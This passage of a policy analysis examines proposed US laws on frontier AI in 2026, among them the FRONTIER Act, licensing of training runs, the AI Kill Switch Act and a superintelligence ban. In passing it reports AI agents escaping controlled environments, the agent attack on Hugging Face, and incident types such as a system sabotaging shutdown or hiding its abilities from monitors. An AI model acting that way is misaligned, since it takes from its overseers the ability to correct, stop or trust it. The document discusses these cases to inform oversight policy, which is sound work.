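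So far the practical burden has been modest. The three state laws closely resemble one another, and the largest developers already publish most of what the laws require. The patchwork argument is mainly about what states might do next, and it would be stronger if a state tried to license training.

Opponents doubt that Congress would keep up. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. That same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, Broadband Breakfast reports. They expected the industry to use the preemption clause in court against many kinds of state measures. The wording gives their fear some basis. Section 9 lets states regulate use only if they impose no substantive duty on developers over training or release, but a developer may have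 to retrain its model to comply with a rule that agents must refuse certain tasks. A company such as OpenAI, which both builds models and runs products, could contest many product rules on this ground.

In February, White House officials wrote that they were "categorically opposed" to Utah's bill, a transparency measure much like SB 53, and proposed no federal requirement to replace it. Preempting state law is easier to defend when a federal rule at least as strong is already in force. The July bill meets that standard for incident reports by the largest developers once the reporting system exists, but not for smaller models or during the bill's first year.

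### The November revision and its rivals

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws that protect people more than federal law does and displace only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that the bill's text had not been published. This federal minimum would close both gaps in Section 9, provided the text treated a state law as stronger wherever federal law imposed no requirement.

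A federal floor would still leave courts with hard comparisons. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline and would presumably be preempted, but SB 53 might be stronger than the federal law in other respects. The revision would have to state whether judges should compare whole laws or single duties. A floor would also give up most of the uniformity that the sponsors first offered to companies.

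The other main change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits of it. The July bill defines catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident, so a company whose research had doubled in speed would not have to report the speedup alone. METR concluded that research at Anthropic had sped up by roughly that much, and the public learned of it because the company gave METR access. A legal duty would not depend on the company's consent and would apply long before release. It would also be the only one of these duties written for the kind of progress that the earliest forecasts describe.

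Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their own bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger". This trigger seems narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. Support for a floor includes at least one Republican, Maloy of Utah, who said companies should show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use, and that her state should have room for its own safeguards.

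| Proposal | Outside checks on developers | State law |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Compliance audits and licensed verifiers for large developers | Barred from regulating development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Compliance audits for large developers, verifiers for very large ones | Barred from adding duties in three areas, with no end date |
| FRONTIER Act, November summary | The same approach, plus audits of recursive self-improvement | Stronger laws survive |
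| SAFE AI Act, outline | An outside check before wide use | Stronger laws survive |

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. Days before the June draft appeared, the president signed an order for federal agencies to review new frontier models on a voluntary basis. Such a review can find a danger before release, but companies can decline it, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to do so. The administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

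Some developers now ask for more than the FRONTIER Act would require. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. The FRONTIER Act has no such checkpoint. A developer could begin a training run once it had registered and published its framework, and the government would intervene only if it found an imminent risk.

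### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed must be reintroduced in the next one.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling. A bill that makes them a floor, which states could exceed, therefore looks likely to pass the House.

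The bill will be harder to get past the Senate and the president. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would need votes from 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The administration wanted preemption from a federal law, and the November revision offers much less of it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

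Even if the FRONTIER Act were signed quickly, long delays would follow, because the July text gives Commerce and the companies time to prepare. The table assumes that Commerce meets every deadline and licenses its first verifier on the day its rules are due.

| Provision | Signed on 31 December 2026 | Signed on 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders; reports at release | At once | At once |
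| Incident reports | By the end of June 2027 | By late December 2027 |
| Frameworks, compliance audits and registration | End of December 2027 | July 2028 |
| Deadline for hiring a verifier | End of June 2028 | Late December 2028 |

The schedule in the first column is very unlikely. Under the second, no provision would be in force in the first half of 2027, and only the emergency power and the release reports would apply for nearly all of the second half. In their November update, Lifland and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The framework provisions would take effect at about Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder, and the verifier provisions would take effect after it. Every provision would be in force by Lifland's April median of mid-2030.

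Congress could shorten the delay for frameworks with little added burden. SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so a federal law could make them enforceable the day it is signed and let Commerce raise the standard later.

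## Proposals to license, pace or halt training

Several proposals would restrict development more tightly than the FRONTIER Act. Some would require a company to get permission before it trains a model or goes into business, and others would ban certain kinds of AI. None had become law by the end of November 2026.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | When | What follows a refusal or breach |
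|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | A federal agency | The developer's case that the model will be safe | Before training and again before release | No training or no release, though the developer can go to court |
| National AI Charter Act | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | Whether the company meets conditions on ownership, management and safety | Before it operates, then every 10 years | No right to operate |
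| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | After the incident | A fine of up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new federal department | What the system can do | During development | Destruction of the system; up to 20 years in prison |

### Permission to train

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests three American agencies as models for an approval scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves its production. The Food and Drug Administration deals with a drug company at every stage, from early research to monitoring after the drug is on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a licence to operate it, and features that prevent accidents.

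An AI developer would have to argue that a model would be safe before starting to train it, and would then need approval to offer the model over the internet or publish its weights. Isolation from outside networks and protection against the weights leaking would correspond to a reactor's safety features.

The scheme Mark and Scher describe has no separate approval for internal use. Anthropic would have needed permission before it trained Claude Mythos Preview and before partners got access on 7 April, but not on 24 February, when its own staff began using the model. The nuclear precedent suggests requiring approval for internal use too, because a reactor's operating licence applies as soon as the reactor runs, whoever buys the electricity.

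The comparison with aircraft is weaker because an engineer can calculate from drawings whether a wing will hold, while no similar calculation can show from a training plan what a model will be able to do. A regulator would therefore have to base the first approval mostly on what an inspector can check in advance, such as security, isolation and how quickly staff can stop the run. It could then let training continue past each checkpoint only if tests of the unfinished model gave acceptable results. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, also relies on tests. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

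Lorica doubts that government agencies could hire enough people who understand these systems. But the regulator would have few decisions to make, because few companies train frontier models. If five companies each planned four large runs a year, it would face 20 decisions. If each decision took 11 weeks, as METR's investigation of Anthropic did, one team could make between four and five a year, so the regulator would need about five teams. Recruiting them would be hard, since AI companies want the same people, but reviewing training runs is a much smaller task than supervising everyone who uses AI.

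Licences can also protect established companies. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. A threshold of 10^26 operations would spare most start-ups, but not a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI. The newcomer would have to wait for approval of its first large model while its competitors earned money from existing ones. Deadlines for the regulator would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it. The disadvantage is easier to justify if licensing covers only a few training runs that could cause a catastrophe than if it covers the whole industry.

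### What the Constitution allows

A US licensing requirement would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as speech. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI strong free-speech protection.

The closest case concerned Bernstein, a researcher who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program in the 1990s. A district court treated the program as speech because he used it to communicate with other researchers. An appeals court did not extend that reasoning to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. The case does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher nevertheless infer from it that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but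 probably does not protect weights, which are lists of numbers that people do not read.

A rule about training or publishing weights would therefore be easier to defend than one about research papers. To keep AI research secret, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A court once accepted such an argument and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published the information. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

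If courts treat AI as speech, a licensing scheme could still be lawful under four conditions:

- the law sets clear standards for approval and refusal;
- the agency decides promptly;
- the developer can appeal to a court;
- the government has the burden of justifying a refusal.

The last condition conflicts with the use of safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer. Legislators could partly reconcile the two by specifying what a safety case must show. The agency could then justify a refusal by identifying what was missing. The duty to decide promptly is also hard to meet, because good evidence takes time to gather. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to decide whether Astra had reached its Critical level.

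These conditions would not apply if a court considered the scheme content-neutral, like a limit on broadcasting hours. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon concerns content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Some judges might find loss of control over AI too abstract to justify a similar restriction.

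An outright moratorium would be more vulnerable in court than a licensing requirement. Either would probably need a new statute, because courts expect Congress to authorise such important decisions clearly, and ordinary agency rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has also written about how to halt dangerous AI work, so opponents of licensing would probably be less confident than Scher that it is lawful.

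### A charter to operate

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license companies instead of individual training runs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October as an outline and not yet introduced as a bill. The proposal borrows from federal bank supervision. Each company would need an independent chief safety officer and a board with a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was safe and complied with the law. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

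A charter would cover a company even if it did not release its best models. The threat of prosecution for perjury would also give executives a personal reason to find out what agents were doing inside the company. But the outline requires approval of a particular system only before release, so a chartered company could apparently start new training runs without approval. Renewal every 10 years would be far too infrequent to make up for this. At the recent rate, agents' time horizon would double 30 times between renewals, though no forecaster can sensibly extrapolate that far.

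Congress is also a poor choice to license the largest companies. National banks get their charters from a regulator, whereas Jayapal's plan would have legislators vote on individual companies that could lobby them. Refusing to renew the charter of a company with millions of customers would be so disruptive that companies might doubt Congress would do it.

The usual objection about incumbents is weaker here, because a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and could not operate in search or social media. These conditions would break up some of the largest technology companies and give opponents many reasons unrelated to safety to vote against the plan. The plan does not yet define "AI company", so a bank or retailer that runs its own agents cannot tell whether it would need a charter.

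### A power to shut systems down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

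Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also appeal to a federal court.

Four kinds of incident count. The first three are a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions or abilities from a monitor, and causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that nobody intended. The fourth is loss of control, which includes pursuing any goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that wording would cover a customer-service agent that started offering refunds on its own initiative.

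However, the bill exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the attack that prompted it, while covering trivial errors by products. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI would rely on that phrase. Congress could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test, and by covering unreleased models.

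Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to order a shutdown quickly enough to stop an intrusion. The July attack supports his view. It was over before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, so a federal order would have come too late. The duty to maintain a working off switch is more useful than the government's power to order its use, because a company's staff can act within seconds of an alarm.

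Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Any minimum standard could have this effect, though the bill reduces the risk a little by requiring the Secretary to update the rules every year.

By late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ended in January. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September a bipartisan group of 10 House members urged their leaders to speed up pending AI bills because agents had escaped from controlled environments.

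### Banning superintelligence and self-improvement

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

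An administration that wanted to stop AI could prolong the pause by delaying the rules, and one that wanted to speed AI up could end it by quickly issuing weak ones. A fixed end date, which Congress could extend, would give the administration less control over how long the pause lasts.

The definition of superintelligence is a greater problem. In their summary, Sanders and Casar define it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring list different criteria, including whether a model can accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Current agents arguably meet the first two already. The bill could therefore ban models already in use if any one criterion were enough. If a model had to meet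 every criterion, a developer could avoid the ban by making its model accept shutdown commands.

Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, and impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed banning recursive self-improvement.

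Lorica asks what a ban on AI "self-improvement" would prohibit. A coding agent that makes a training program run faster improves the next model a little. An agent that designs experiments, runs them and picks the best result does much more, but people may still choose the goal and approve the outcome. Companies already use AI at many points between these two, so a ban could cover nearly all current AI development or almost none of it, depending on how it defines the term.

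A law could avoid the term "self-improvement" and regulate specific conduct. For example, it could bar a company from changing how it trains its next model until a named employee had reviewed the change. An inspector could check the records, and no court would need to decide when self-improvement had begun. The law would also have to limit how many changes one person could approve, or reviews could be too rushed. If agents proposed 3,000 changes a day and 30 people reviewed them, each reviewer would have about five minutes per change in an eight-hour day.

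Another proposal would require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for internal research. This would let outsiders find faults first and stop a company from secretly using its best model to build a better one. If time horizons double every four months, the wait would leave a company's researchers with agents whose horizons were about 40% to 80% shorter than those of its newest models, which could slow AI research considerably.

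Lorica objects that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools. The rule could also encourage dangerous releases. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview too risky for general release, so under this rule it would have had to either keep the model out of its research indefinitely or release it against its own judgment. Testing a model in a copy of the company's research environment before internal use would address the danger more directly.

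### Calls for a shared slowdown

Some of the people who build frontier models also want to slow down. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* called for a shared slowdown in July 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a similar appeal in September. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly with its own help, and the Hugging Face attack showed what agents might do when they were more capable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

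1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not propose a halt. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company keeps its promises, but the plan as reported gives them no power to stop a training run. Amodei says parts of the second step need government support because they are legally difficult. Antitrust law is probably one obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products.

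Support for his call may be weaker than it sounds. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed it but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would slow releases while internal models kept improving, so model theft, model escape and automated research would be as dangerous as before.

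Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei regards five elements as the minimum for any effective law and opposes broad preemption of state rules. thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set an example of safety, and that this encourages others to race too. He also considers Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, even if every company copied them.

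### How much faster AI research has become

The urgency of these calls depends on how much AI is speeding up its own development. If METR's November estimate for Anthropic is right, work that used to take the company a year now takes about six months, with a plausible range of four to nine months.

The public evidence does not establish a sustained doubling. METR's range extends well below two and covers one company over a short period. In November, Anthropic said only that it might soon reach its own threshold for a doubling. Naam's figures on real research tasks and Imas and Garicano's finding about spending also cast doubt on it.

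The choice of rule depends on what is causing the acceleration. If the main cause is spending, a cap on computation would slow the acceleration. If the main cause is AI agents doing research, a company could keep accelerating under the same cap, and a regulator would have to limit the company's use of those agents.

### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make models safer. Gaining that much time would take a severe slowdown. If a critical ability is T months away at full speed, and companies slow to a fraction f of that speed, they gain:

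extra months = T × (1/f − 1)

| Time left at full speed | Speed that gains one year | Speed that gains two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 20% |
| 12 months | 50% | 33% |
| 24 months | 67% | 50% |

In September Amodei warned that misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. To delay that capability by a year, companies would have had to immediately slow development by between half and two-thirds. OpenAI's pauses of 11 days and two weeks were much shorter than that delay.

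One extra year would give legislators time for about one legislative cycle at the speed of California's SB 53, which took 12 months. Two years would cover roughly the period from the introduction of the vetoed SB 1047 to the start of SB 53's duties. At the EU's pace of 63 months, one year would cover 19% of a cycle and two years 38%. Even under the FRONTIER Act, companies would not need a verifier until 18 months after the president signed it. A slowdown would therefore help legislators who already had a bill ready much more than those who began drafting only after it started.

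### Rivals abroad and the problem of checking

The most common objection is that rivals, above all in China, would continue training. Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop others from stealing or copying American models.

If only one side slows down, its lead limits how long it can delay the frontier. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after 12 months, in which the Americans have done six months' work, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. If the Americans slow to a quarter of their speed, their rivals catch up after eight months, and the delay is again six months. Delaying the frontier by a year therefore requires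 a lead of at least a year, or the rival's agreement. The delay could be longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, since they would then slow down too.

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that competitors catch up within months suggests the opposite. If they are right, whoever slows down alone has months before others catch up, which may be enough time to repair a security flaw but not to pass a law. The worry about losing a lead applies much less to rules on containment and security, which slow a company only a little and make its models harder to steal.

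An agreement with a rival would need verification. Large pre-training runs are the easiest to check, because they occupy tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks, and inspectors could visit the data centres. It would be much harder to check whether a company was using agents to speed up its research, since the same chips also serve customers. A cap on the computation used in any one training run is therefore easier to verify than a limit on the rate of progress.

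Embedded evaluators could examine both, but only where a government admits them. China and the United States would each be unlikely to admit the other's evaluators to its leading companies. Even evaluators who have access may not check everything. For example, METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes to its safeguards. These difficulties count most against a treaty. A domestic law is easier to enforce because a government can inspect its own companies and punish false records.

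Neither the US nor the Chinese government has welcomed a slowdown. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments could use the channel to warn each other about an escaped agent without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance, but it would not limit anyone's training.
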